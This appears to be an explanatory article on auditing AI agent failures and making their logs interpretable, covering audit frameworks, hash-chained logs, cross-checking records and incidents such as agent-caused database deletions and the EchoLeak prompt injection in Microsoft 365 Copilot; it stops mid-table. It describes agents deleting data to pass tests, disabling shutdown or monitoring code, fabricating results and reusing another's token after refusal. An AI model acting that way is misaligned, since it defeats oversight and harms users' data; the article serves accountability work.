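# Auditability of AI systems and what makes their failure logs interpretable

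## What it means to audit an AI system's failure, and why safety depends on it

Auditing an AI system's failure means using the records the system left behind to work out what it did, why, and what people should change as a result. The job has grown as AI systems have moved from answering questions to acting. A chatbot returns text to the user, whereas an AI agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools such as a browser, an email client or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains that an agent can search files, write code, use login keys and contact outside services on a user's behalf. At each step, the model reads what has happened so far and sends a command to a tool, and the result is added to what the model reads at the next step.

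The software around the model usually keeps a log, which is a time-ordered record of events: at 14:02 the agent called the database tool, at 14:03 the tool returned an error. A transcript holds the whole text of one run, including the instructions, the model's reasoning, every tool call and every result. The reasoning, called the chain of thought, is text the model writes to itself before it answers or acts. An investigator cannot assume that this text reports what drove an action, even though it is the natural place to look for a reason.

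### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Suppose a company's agent reads some customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and, if it did not, who or what was responsible. Auditability is the property that makes this possible, and a system has it when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence. Auditing means reconstructing the behaviour from that evidence, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility. The company might want accountability and hire a good auditor, but still be unable to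 establish what happened because nobody set up the email tool to keep a copy of what it sent.

The paper's main claim, that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, nearly follows from these definitions. Nian and colleagues also make a more substantive claim about practice. They argue that in most deployed agent systems nobody can answer the questions about the email with confidence, because the records often lack retries, approvals and hand-overs between agents, and seldom have any protection against silent alteration. Their evidence that this is widespread is indirect. They scanned six open-source agent projects with their own tool, found 617 security weaknesses and treated those as a sign that the stricter demands of an audit would also go unmet. They concede that they examined no commercial system and did not carry out a complete audit.

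Live monitoring differs from auditing in that a person or program watches the run as it happens and can raise an alarm or stop an action. A monitor has to work quickly and doesn't need to keep records, while an auditor can take weeks but has only the records someone chose to keep. A monitoring dashboard can resemble an audit log because it displays many of the same events. Nian and colleagues point out that a dashboard that shows prompts and tool names can still lack approvals, the caller's identity and any guarantee against later changes. An operator can then see that something happened but can't establish whether it broke a rule.

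### One log line, three causes

According to Nian and colleagues, an audit ends in a verdict on five things: the action, its context, whether it complied, who was responsible and how well protected the evidence is. They base their five dimensions of auditability on these, and so leave out the reason for the action. They hold that interpretability largely comes with good records, which are detailed enough for someone to reconstruct each action. A constructed example can show that this is too hopeful.

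In a hypothetical example, a software company gives a coding agent access to its databases. One morning the table of customer orders is missing from production, the live system that customers use, but it is intact in staging, a separate copy where engineers try things out. The log has one relevant line, which records that at 09:14 the agent sent the database tool a command to delete the table "orders" in production, and that the command succeeded. The line is accurate and nobody has tampered with it. Any of the following sequences of events could have produced it.

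An engineer told an AI agent to "clear out the old orders data before the release". The engineer meant a leftover table in staging, but the agent deleted the live table.

Another possibility is that the instruction clearly named staging. The agent queried a tool to find out which environment it was connected to, and the tool returned "staging" because its configuration file was outdated. Every step the agent took after that was reasonable.

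Another possibility is that the engineer had asked the agent to get a failing test to pass. The test failed because the orders table contained malformed rows, and deleting the table made it pass because there was nothing left to check. The agent had the correct environment name and an instruction to leave production data alone, but it deleted the table anyway.

A causal explanation states what would have had to be different for the failure not to occur. The log line records only the event. Each history that could have led to that event has its own causal explanation and needs a different repair.

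| Cause | What would have had to be different | Fix that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | The engineer names the table and the environment | Require a named target for every deletion; have the agent ask when there is none |
| Wrong environment name | The tool returns "production" | Repair the tool; check the environment against a second source before any deletion |
| Shortcut to pass the test | The agent repairs the rows or reports that it cannot | Put the test's data out of the agent's reach; search earlier runs for similar conduct; take the matter to the model's developer |

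Suppose the company picks the wrong row. If it blames the instruction when the tool was at fault, it writes a guide to clear instructions, and the next agent is clearly told to delete a staging table but deletes a production one. Requiring human approval also fails if the approval screen takes its information from the same tool, because the engineer reads "delete orders in staging?" and clicks yes. If the company repairs the tool when the cause was the shortcut, the repair changes nothing, because the agent already had the right name. Next time the agent may edit the test to make it pass, which no customer would notice and nobody would investigate. Training the model against shortcuts doesn't help when an engineer writes "old orders data" but means one particular table.

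Removing the agent's permission to delete production tables would prevent this loss whichever of the three causes was responsible, and a sensible company would do it the same day. But the cause would remain and could produce a different loss. For example, a tool that returns the wrong environment name will also misdirect updates and payments.

The full transcript would narrow down the possible causes considerably, since it contains both the engineer's instruction and the tool's reply. But it may not distinguish a misreading from a shortcut, because the agent's words can fit either. In that case, the auditor has to rerun the agent with one condition changed and see whether the deletion still happens.

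In a case close to the constructed one, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, on 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted it with a single request to the company's cloud host, Railway. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account and prints the request in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request consists of an access token, an instruction to delete and the identifier of a storage volume, so it doesn't show why the agent sent it. Railway's system handled it as it would have handled a command from an engineer or an automated script.

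There are several explanations for the deletion. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that when Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had been trying to fix a credential mismatch and had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. Crane put more weight on the surrounding systems, which allowed a single call to wipe a volume and its backups without confirmation. Abdelwahab points to an access token that gave access to the whole account when a narrower one would have been enough, and to drift in the agent's interpretation of its task. These explanations are compatible. The data might well have survived if any one of these conditions had been absent, so each is a possible explanation with its own fix. The agent's explanation is the weakest evidence because the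 agent produced it on request after the deletion, and it is not part of the record of what led up to it.

Railway's fix made every deletion reversible for 48 hours, whichever route the request takes. This protects its customers against this kind of request, whatever prompts it, but does not change an agent's tendency to act on a guess about which environment it is in. Three months later, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade report, reported that another database was lost after a newer model, Claude Opus 5, confused the production environment with the test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

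### Why safety depends on it

Choosing the right fix matters most when the failure may have been intentional. The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused and was, for instance, trying to make the program respond faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the model was deliberately subverting oversight, it will find a way round the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive measures. The essay uses the term "model forensics" for investigating whether a failure was a mistake, in which the system causes harm without realising it, or misalignment, in which the system knows that it is violating the user's intent and goes ahead. In the constructed example, the deletion was a mistake if the ambiguous instruction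 or the wrong environment name caused it, but it looks much more like misalignment if the shortcut did.

The same action can be an accident or a warning sign. The paper *Model Incrimination* argues that behaviour alone cannot establish misalignment, because a concerning action can have a benign cause such as confusion. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten alarming cases that looked different on closer inspection. Models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which suggested a drive for self-preservation, but the behaviour disappeared when researchers made it clear that the shutdown instruction took priority. Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results when testers planted defamatory material about Anthropic, its developer, among the real ones. This suggested deception, but Anthropic traced it to training in which the model had learned to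 ignore planted text.

The list is meant to persuade, and it doesn't show how often an alarming action turns out to be harmless. Some of its entries are benign only in a narrow sense. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions because its drive to finish the user's task outweighed the risk of the action. The model wasn't plotting against the user, but a company would still want to know about this behaviour before giving it access to a database. Treating harmless actions as sinister also does harm, since a run of sensational stories about AI behaviour makes a later true case harder to believe. To do better than guess, investigators need at least the complete transcript and a snapshot of the files the agent was working on, both saved before anyone had reason to suspect the run.

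Assigning responsibility for a failure also depends on the record, as a dispute about an Amazon outage in December 2025 illustrates. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the Financial Times cited people familiar with the incident who said that Amazon's coding agent Kiro decided to "delete and re-create the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was user error in configuring access controls, not AI. GeekWire treated the story as an example of the underlying question of who, or what, is responsible when something goes wrong. Both accounts could be true, since a person may have set the permissions too broadly and the agent may have then used them.

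Which explanation is correct matters for safety. Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access, which fits the cause it named. If the agent's preference for deleting over repairing also contributed, peer review leaves that preference unchanged, and the agent could still act on it wherever no one reviews its work. Amazon's statement includes no log or transcript that would let an outsider judge whether the preference played a part.

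The same statement gives a good reason to audit small failures. The outage affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions and drew no customer inquiries, but the company still reviewed it and added safeguards because it makes a practice of learning from incidents whatever their impact on customers. A near miss can reveal as much about a cause as a disaster does, while doing far less harm.

Records also make safety claims checkable. A developer may promise that its agent never deletes production data without approval. If the log does not store approvals, nobody can confirm or refute the promise. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) classifies a claim as undecidable when a record it depends on is lost.

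### The objection that an audit comes too late

One objection to auditing is that it begins only after the harm, so the effort should go into blocking dangerous actions before they run. Nian and colleagues agree that blocking matters a great deal, but reply that a blocked action still needs an explanation and an allowed one still needs a trace. If a filter stops an agent from deleting the orders table, someone still has to find out whether the agent misread its instructions or was trying to make a test pass, because the filter will not cover the next thing it tries. Blocking and auditing can also share machinery, since the checkpoint that decides whether to allow a command can write the record at the same time.

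They also argue that better-trained models will not make audits unnecessary, because many failures come from tools, outside services and human approvals, which training the model does not change. For example, the wrong environment name would have misled even a flawless agent.

The broader reply is that most serious failures have precursors, smaller or earlier events with the same cause. The losses described above fit that pattern. The Financial Times's sources attributed a deleted environment in December 2025 to an agent, PocketOS lost its database in April 2026, and in July another agent mistook a production system for a test system. An audit of the April deletion came too late to help PocketOS, but three months before the July failure. Three cases do not establish that most serious failures have precursors, however. Auditing helps with failures that recur, but not with one that is irreparable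 the first time it happens, unless milder signs came before it and somebody kept the records.

There is now broad agreement that AI agents should be auditable. Researchers, AI developers and government bodies met in Singapore in May 2026, and the consensus document that followed, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under this principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and after it. The contributors want developers to log the commands an agent sent, the plans it rejected and the influence of retrieved information on its decisions, so the logs would cover reasons as well as events. They describe their findings on agents as exploratory and acknowledge that developers and governments have converged less here than in older areas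 of AI risk.

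## Stating the question and the evidence that would settle it

Even when an agent logs everything, investigators need to state their question about a failure before they can tell whether the logs settle it. Suppose an agent has emailed a confidential document to the wrong person. A list of times and recipients is enough to establish that the email went out. To establish that a person had approved sending that document to that recipient, an investigator needs a record of the approval that identifies both the document and the recipient, however many other entries the log contains.

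*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) grades the evidence in each case separately for eight kinds of question, including who performed the action, on whose authority and under which rule. The evidence for each question may be sufficient, partial, missing, opaque or conflicting. Solozobov says a method overclaims when it calls the evidence sufficient because a record exists, even though the record lacks something needed to answer the question.

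Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events, a duty that starts to apply in December 2027. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

### What makes a claim auditable

The paper's remedy is to start from the claim and work back to the records. A claim about an agent is auditable when someone has specified four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

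- the policy, and which version of it;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records needed to settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them;
- the decision rule that leads from the records to a verdict.

The claim "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these, so it fails this test before anyone opens a log. The test comes from assurance work, in which an accountant checks a company's statement against agreed criteria. Before taking the job, the accountant asks whether the criteria are suitable and whether the evidence can be obtained.

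Stating the claim before examining the evidence stops people from adjusting the claim to fit. Otherwise, an operator who finds an unapproved email could decide that the policy applied only to large attachments. It also matters who wrote each log entry, because an agent's own record that it had approval is weaker evidence than a record made by a separate system.

The paper allows three verdicts on a claim that every action in scope met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one genuine action in scope broke the policy. If the violation is an absence, such as a missing approval, the record that should hold the approval must be complete for the period. The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each action complied. Otherwise, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor must name the missing record.

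The claim is therefore much harder to support than to contradict. If an agent sent 1,000 emails, one bad email contradicts the claim, but finding 999 good ones leaves it undecidable until someone accounts for the last email.

### One claim under five states of the evidence

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* uses a hypothetical case in which a firm's agent reads, summarises and emails documents from a folder. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". This statement doesn't specify a policy, period or record, so the paper replaces it with the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7.

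P-7 requires each such email to be covered by a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorisation server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email went out. The rewritten claim is narrower than the firm's statement because it leaves out emails without attachments and allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once.

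Three systems write the records. The agent keeps its own log, the authorisation server logs grants, and the mail gateway, through which all external email must pass, logs deliveries.

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lets the agent email any domain and includes an approval step. The auditor can tell from this what the agent could do, but can't settle the claim about March because a configuration doesn't record emails.

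State B adds all three logs for one email. The agent's log identifies a grant, and the server's log shows that a user called Alvarez approved that grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and file. The gateway's log shows a delivery at 10:02:15 with a matching hash. Three separately written records therefore show that this email met P-7. The claim still isn't supported, because the auditor hasn't yet matched every other March delivery to a grant.

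In State C, the agent emailed a document to a press address after Alvarez's account confirmed the action in the agent's chat window. The gateway logged the delivery, but the server's log contains no grant covering it. If the server's log is complete for the relevant period, this one email contradicts the claim for the whole of March. An auditor with only the agent's log might have mistaken the confirmation for an approval. A draft standard on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) states that such a confirmation is not authorisation by itself. The verdict doesn't show what Alvarez meant to do, which the paper lists as impossible to establish even with every record present.

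In state D, the agent's log names no grant for another email and lacks the identifier that would link the email to the other logs. The firm also lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. No surviving record contains a grant, but one may have existed, so the verdict is undecidable. Recovering the lost log could change the verdict in either direction.

This result favours a careless or dishonest operator, because losing a log is better for the operator than keeping one that shows a violation. The paper partly addresses this by reporting the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure, but it leaves open whether missing records should ever count as a violation. A buyer or regulator could settle that in advance by writing into the decision rule that missing records count against the operator.

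In State E, the agent's log is signed and passes every check for tampering. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway's log shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route the log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no grant for the fourth email, but that doesn't contradict the claim, because nobody has established that the agent sent it. If the gateway had also recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could tell whether the agent sent the fourth.

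### Five questions for the record

The case builds on Nian and colleagues' five dimensions of auditability, each of which addresses a question an auditor has to ask.

| Dimension | The auditor's question | Example of a record that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log notes a database call but not the query or the data returned |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log shows an email, but not that a filter blocked the first version and a person approved the second |
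| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether it complied? | The log has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log shows that one agent called a service, but not that another had delegated the task to it |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the evidence? | Staff can edit the log without leaving a trace |

Nian and colleagues give each dimension two measures. For action recoverability, these are coverage and record fidelity. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. To calculate record fidelity, they divide the number of fields kept for each recorded action by the number needed to reconstruct the action's effect, then average the results.

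Suppose an agent makes ten database calls, and reconstructing each call takes five fields. A log that includes all ten calls but only two of the fields for each has a coverage of 1 and a record fidelity of 0.4. Another log might include only five of the calls but all five fields for each, which gives a coverage of 0.5 and a fidelity of 1. Fidelity can be perfect even when half the actions are missing because it is averaged only over the actions that were logged.

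A run counts as auditable when its main measures pass thresholds set by whoever deploys the system. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they give no guidance on setting these thresholds, so two companies with the same logs could reach opposite conclusions about whether their agents are auditable. They also acknowledge that when a phase such as approval is missing from the log, their measure of lifecycle coverage cannot by itself show whether it never happened or nobody recorded it.

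### How one missing field blocks a question

Each policy that a program can check needs a certain set of fields. Nian and colleagues prove that if one of those fields is missing from every log entry that could bear on the policy, the policy is undecidable from that log, however many events the log contains.

For example, suppose a log of 10,000 emails gives the time, sender and recipient of each but not the attachment's hash. An auditor can't use it to establish that any email carried the approved document. Another 10,000 entries in the same format would not help, and neither would later analysis if the hash left no trace anywhere else. One decision about the log's format, perhaps made by an engineer to save storage, can stop an auditor from ever learning which document went to whom.

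The proof assumes that a verdict needs every field in the set, but in practice some verdicts need fewer. P-7 requires a grant that names both the recipient and the file. If the complete server log contained no grant for a recipient, an auditor could establish a violation without knowing which file the agent sent. Establishing compliance would always require the hash.

Standards can have the same gap as carelessly designed logs. The IETF draft sets seven minimum fields for audit records. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, these include the action requested but not details such as the recipient. An agent's log with only those seven fields could not show that an email met P-7.

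Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, measured the same problem in a different kind of record. He listed ten questions that the record of a disputed decision should answer and applied them to an EU database in which online platforms file their reasons for restricting content. The database's format had room for full answers to four questions, partial answers to two and no answer to the other four, which included how to challenge the decision and whether anyone could derive it again from the record. Platforms could have covered these four in free text, but only two of 25 real statements, each from a different platform, addressed any of them. The sample is small, and a language model coded it, with Brandes checking the results.

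A record can have every required field and still be too vague to use, or false. Brandes took three synthetic records and made 164 variants, each with one defect. An automatic check against his format rejected every variant that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule and scope fields were blank. A person has to judge whether an entry is specific enough to use. No check on the record can establish whether the entry is true, and Brandes notes that a false record passes every check.

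### Integrity and completeness

Many operators protect their logs against later changes and then describe them as complete. Integrity means that nobody has altered the recorded entries, whereas completeness means that every event that mattered was recorded. Nian and colleagues grade integrity on four levels:

- At level 0, anyone with access can change entries unnoticed.
- At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography ties them together.
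- At level 2, a hash chain links the entries.
- At level 3, digital signatures let a third party verify the entries without relying on the system that produced them.

All four levels concern entries that exist. A small hash chain, with made-up and shortened hashes, shows why that matters.

| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, emailed contract to lawyer | none | 7c1 |
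| 2 | 11:15, emailed summary to lawyer | 7c1 | b40 |
| 3 | 14:30, emailed invoice to lawyer | b40 | e92 |

The software computes each entry's hash from its content and the previous entry's hash. If someone later changes the recipient in entry 1, entry 1's hash is no longer 7c1 and doesn't match the value stored in entry 2. Updating that value changes entry 2's hash and breaks its link to entry 3. Deleting entry 2 leaves entry 3 storing a hash that matches no entry.

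Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every hash and produce a new, consistent chain. The operator can guard against this by giving the latest hash, e92, to an outside party as a checkpoint, since a rewritten chain would end in a different value.

Suppose that at 12:40 the agent also emailed a document to a journalist, and the software never wrote an entry for it. At 14:30 the software stored b40, the hash of the last entry it had written, in entry 3. Every stored hash still matches the entry before it, and the final hash matches the checkpoint. The chain gives no sign of a fourth email because the hashes are computed only from entries the software wrote.

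*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that combines hash chains with checkpoints on a public blockchain. On synthetic workloads, it detected every edit, deletion and reordering they tried, with no false alarms, and added about 48 microseconds per event. They explicitly do not aim to guarantee a complete log, because the recorder protects only the events that reach it.

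*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that protections such as signatures, hashes and checkpoints can't reveal an action left out of the log. The proof compares two possible histories. In one, the agent sent two emails, both with valid grants. In the other, it also sent a third without a grant and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, but the claim that every email had a grant is true only in the first. "Supported" would therefore be wrong for the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, so the only sound verdict from that log is "undecidable". The signatures, hashes and checkpoints are also the same in both histories, so they can't change the verdict.

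### Checking the log against a second record

To tell the two histories apart, the auditor needs a record of the same actions written by something other than the agent, such as the mail gateway's log. Financial auditors already compare two sets of records in both directions, testing separately whether recorded transactions happened and whether the books include every transaction.

Suppose the agent's log lists 20 external emails in March and the gateway's log also lists 20 from the agent's account. Comparing the totals would reveal no problem, but when the auditor matches the emails one by one, only 19 pair up. The gateway's log has a delivery that is missing from the agent's log, so the agent's log left something out or somebody else used the account. The agent's log also has an entry with no matching delivery, so the email failed before it reached the gateway or the entry is false.

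In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on coding agents. An agent's harness, the software that runs it and calls its tools, usually writes the only record of the run. The researchers made one harness omit or invent material in its record on 28 runs, while protecting that record with a hash chain. The chain verified on all 28 runs, but comparing the record in both directions with a separate ledger kept outside the harness exposed the false record every time.

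In that test, Dai and colleagues knew what was false. They then fixed their comparison rules before applying them to new runs with a model from a different developer. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented or changed material raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

Records can also be incomplete when nobody interferes. When a model requests several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects the reply and records neither it nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent as released and found that tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs. Overall, they judged 33 of 365 unaltered records misleading, nearly all from SWE-agent, but a reader can't tell from a record whether it is one of the 33. They also examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check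 without trusting the software that wrote it.

Reading a record carefully was a poor substitute for checking it against a second one, because a record can be easy to follow and still be wrong. The AI models that Dai and colleagues used as readers named the fault correctly in 74% to 91% of runs in the main set. But the most reliable model noticed only about half of the altered records, and human readers, by majority vote, caught 37%.

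An independent record can still be incomplete, because a gateway can't log an email that bypasses it. Even when the log is complete, the auditor has to trust the people who run the gateway. In the constructed case, the three systems that write the records are independent of the agent and its team, but all three belong to the firm. Their records help if the agent's log is faulty, but much less if the firm wants to hide an email. Dai and colleagues addressed this by retrieving the model provider's own copies of 708 model calls, all of which matched their ledger. Their tasks lasted seven minutes at most, so the results don't show how well the method works on runs of many hours.

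### Whether a full record explains the failure

An auditor can establish what happened if the log has the right fields, is protected against changes and can be compared with a second record. Nian and colleagues hold that good records also bring interpretability, but they base this on record fidelity, which covers only the fields needed to reconstruct an action's outward effect. A complete entry for the deleted orders table would meet that standard and still be consistent with three different causes of the deletion.

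The email to the press address is a harder test because even a complete record of what the agent did may not show why it sent the email. Suppose every entry is complete, including the text of each file the agent read, and one file contains a planted instruction to send a copy to that address. The instruction may have caused the email, but the agent may also have ignored it and picked the wrong address from a contact list, or misunderstood what Alvarez asked for. The record establishes that the agent read the instruction before it sent the email, but not whether it would have sent the email without the instruction.

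Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a label assigned by reading a finished transcript cannot separate a cause from something that merely accompanies it. For example, they analysed 9,199 runs in which an attack succeeded, taken from ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs for studying attacks. In 84.9% of them, harmful content arrived in a response from an outside service. That share mostly reflects how ActBench was built, since 84.6% of its labelled tasks used this route, so it does not show that such responses are especially dangerous. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, Pakhomov and Nijkamp could not establish a difference between the routes in either direction.

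Records also often omit the links between steps. Zhao (2026), a co-author of both *Auditable Agents* and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, observes in *GRADE* that traces show what agents did but leave implicit what each step relied on. Zhao proposes labeling each dependency by whether the trace shows it, extra logging declares it, or an analyst inferred it under an assumption. Inferred links need caution. In one test of how well the recovered links predicted failure, Zhao could not distinguish them from a fake set that had the same number of links per step but connected different steps.

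In their defence, Nian and colleagues restrict their framework to rules a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". A complete record can be enough to determine whether the agent broke such a rule, whatever the cause, so their claim about interpretability is reasonable on those terms. But the verdict on P-7 is the same whether the cause was the planted instruction, the contact list or a misunderstood request, so an engineer can't use it to work out which of them to fix.

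Fixing the question first also applies to claims about causes. An auditor who claims that the planted instruction caused the email could decide in advance to rerun the agent several times from the same point, with and without that text, and to treat the claim as contradicted if the email goes out just as often without it. This claim requires different records from those for P-7, because the auditor needs everything required to restart the agent from that point.

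Even the question "which step caused it?" can be too vague. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, simulated a four-step process in which one step retrieves information and a later tool call usually acts on it. By one rule, the cause is the step at which the outcome became inevitable, which was the tool call in all 60 runs. By another measure, it is the step whose own choice made the most difference, which was the retrieval in 52 of them. Mahale regards both answers as defensible because they answer different questions. In the email case, two auditors could read the same complete record correctly and still name different causes, one the planted instruction and the other the click that confirmed the email.

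## Choosing what to record

The log fields that show whether an agent broke a rule often don't show why, so a company that wants to prevent a repeat has to record more than its rules require. The most useful fields to add are those whose contents would vary with the cause.

### What each layer of a record can explain

The log line for the deleted orders table is consistent with all three possible causes of the deletion. Recording three more fields would mostly distinguish them.

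| Field added to the log line | Ambiguous instruction | Wrong environment name | Shortcut to pass the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's instruction | "Clear out the old orders data before the release" | Names the staging table | Asks for a passing test and puts production data off limits |
| The environment tool's reply | "production", or the agent never asked | "staging" | "production" |
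| Test results before and after the deletion | No test involved | No test involved | Fails, then passes |

An investigator can identify the ambiguous case from the instruction, because in the other two cases the engineer had ruled out deleting the production table. The case with the wrong environment name can be identified from the tool's reply. The company would have that reply if it logged every tool call with its arguments and results, but not if it logged only the commands that change data. The test results suggest that the agent took the shortcut but don't prove it, since the agent may have misread the instruction and treated the live table as disposable test data.

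A model's context is everything it read before it acted, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's instructions, files, web pages and tool results. A copy of what a tool returned may differ from what the model read, because the harness, the software that passes results to the model, can cut them short. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that fails to correct a bug because it doesn't see all the error messages in the terminal. An auditor who had only the terminal's output would conclude that the agent ignored the errors, but could trace the fault to the harness if the log also held the text that reached the model.

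Recording versions helps engineers explain failures that begin on a particular date. In the orders case, the tool's reply shows that the environment name was wrong, but not why. If the log also recorded which configuration file the tool loaded and when someone last updated it, an engineer could trace the error to the outdated file.

Models and prompts change too. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users excessively. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI thought the cause may have been a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. A transcript of a single conversation could not have revealed this. The following month, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations after someone modified its system prompt. A dated list of changes lets investigators check whether a problem began with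 an update. They also need the exact versions and settings, such as how much randomness the model used in choosing its words, to rerun the system.

Refused attempts, retries and approvals show what led to an action. Suppose the database refused an agent's command to delete the orders table, and the agent then sent the same command with another employee's access token. The refusal would make an honest misunderstanding much less plausible, but a log of only successful commands would omit it. Nian and colleagues point out that unless an auditor can see that a filter blocked the first version of an email, they can't tell whether the second was an attempt to get around the policy.

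Nian and colleagues suggest that the software may need to write a marker whenever a phase such as approval begins or ends, to distinguish steps that never happened from steps that nobody recorded. An approval phase that opened and never closed would then appear as a gap. They consider the measurement problem unsolved, and a marker can't help if the software that should write it fails.

The model's reasoning text can be the most direct clue to a shortcut. During one evaluation of an OpenAI agent, the chain of thought contained a plan to cheat by skipping tests. If the agent that deleted the orders table had written that an empty table would make the test pass, the auditor would have good reason to check for a shortcut first. That would only be a lead, but reasoning text is worth keeping because nobody can recover it later if it wasn't saved.

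A log can also record the model's internal states, the numbers it computes as it processes each token (a word or part of a word). These could help researchers find out which concepts influenced an action, but storing them all is rarely practical. A model with 80 layers, each producing 8,192 two-byte numbers per token, would generate about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 131 gigabytes for a run of 100,000 tokens. The text of the same run would take up about 0.4 megabytes.

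A better plan is to keep the complete input and exact model version, so that researchers can recompute the internal states for the few runs that matter. Recomputing them requires access to the model's inner workings. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues want developers to offer investigators secure access, for example on the developer's premises.

### Matching the fields to the possible causes

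Ezell and colleagues organise these choices with a framework based partly on accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes from an organisation's practices to an individual's error. The framework divides the causes of agent incidents into three kinds and links each to the information that could confirm or rule it out.

| Kind of cause | What it includes | Information that bears on it |
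|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, system prompt, harness | System documentation, change logs, system prompts, harness logs |
| Contextual factors | The task as the user set it, the tools, the information available | User prompts, outside content, tool versions, permissions, errors and state |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or carry out an action properly | Reasoning text, the model's responses and actions |

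Reasoning text, actions and basic details such as timestamps also help identify the other two kinds of cause. Most of the remaining fields help identify only one kind, so a company that doesn't record a group of them loses the explanations those fields would support. For example, a company with perfect transcripts but no change logs will struggle to identify a fault introduced by an update.

The wrong environment name is a contextual factor, because the tool malfunctioned. The ambiguous instruction is also contextual, but if a careful reader would have asked which table the engineer meant, the agent also made an error of understanding. The shortcut is an error of decision-making, though a system factor may also have contributed, such as training that rewarded passing tests by any means.

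Calling the deletion a "decision-making error" describes it without explaining it. Ezell and colleagues accept that cognitive errors arise from system and contextual factors, and don't assume that agents think as people do. They use the labels to suggest hypotheses and find similar failures across incidents. An investigator who stops at the label has no fix to propose, because the company can change only the training, the harness, the tools or the task.

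The paper applies its framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to a company's email and documents. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability, but the public advisories only partly explain each kind of cause. Copilot's filters missed the malicious email, but Microsoft has not published how they work. It is also unclear which wordings would have succeeded.

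The public information doesn't show whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Marking outside text more clearly might help with the first problem but would do little about the second. To find out which occurred, investigators would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning text and the outputs. To judge whether Microsoft's patch addressed the cause, they would also need the filters' change log.

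### The test car that did not stop

A fatal crash in 2018 shows how much a single layer of the record can explain. On the evening of 18 March, a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing on public roads in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's own automated driving system was in control, with a human operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the system's data.

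Speed and braking data alone show only that the car did not stop, and its speed could mislead someone trying to work out what went wrong. The car slowed from 44.8 mph to 43.2 mph between 4.2 and 1.2 seconds before impact because of a planned right turn at the next junction, but this could look like a weak attempt to brake for the pedestrian.

The system also stored how it classified each object it detected and where it predicted the object would go. In the table below, "static" means the system predicted that the object would not move.

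| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path or response |
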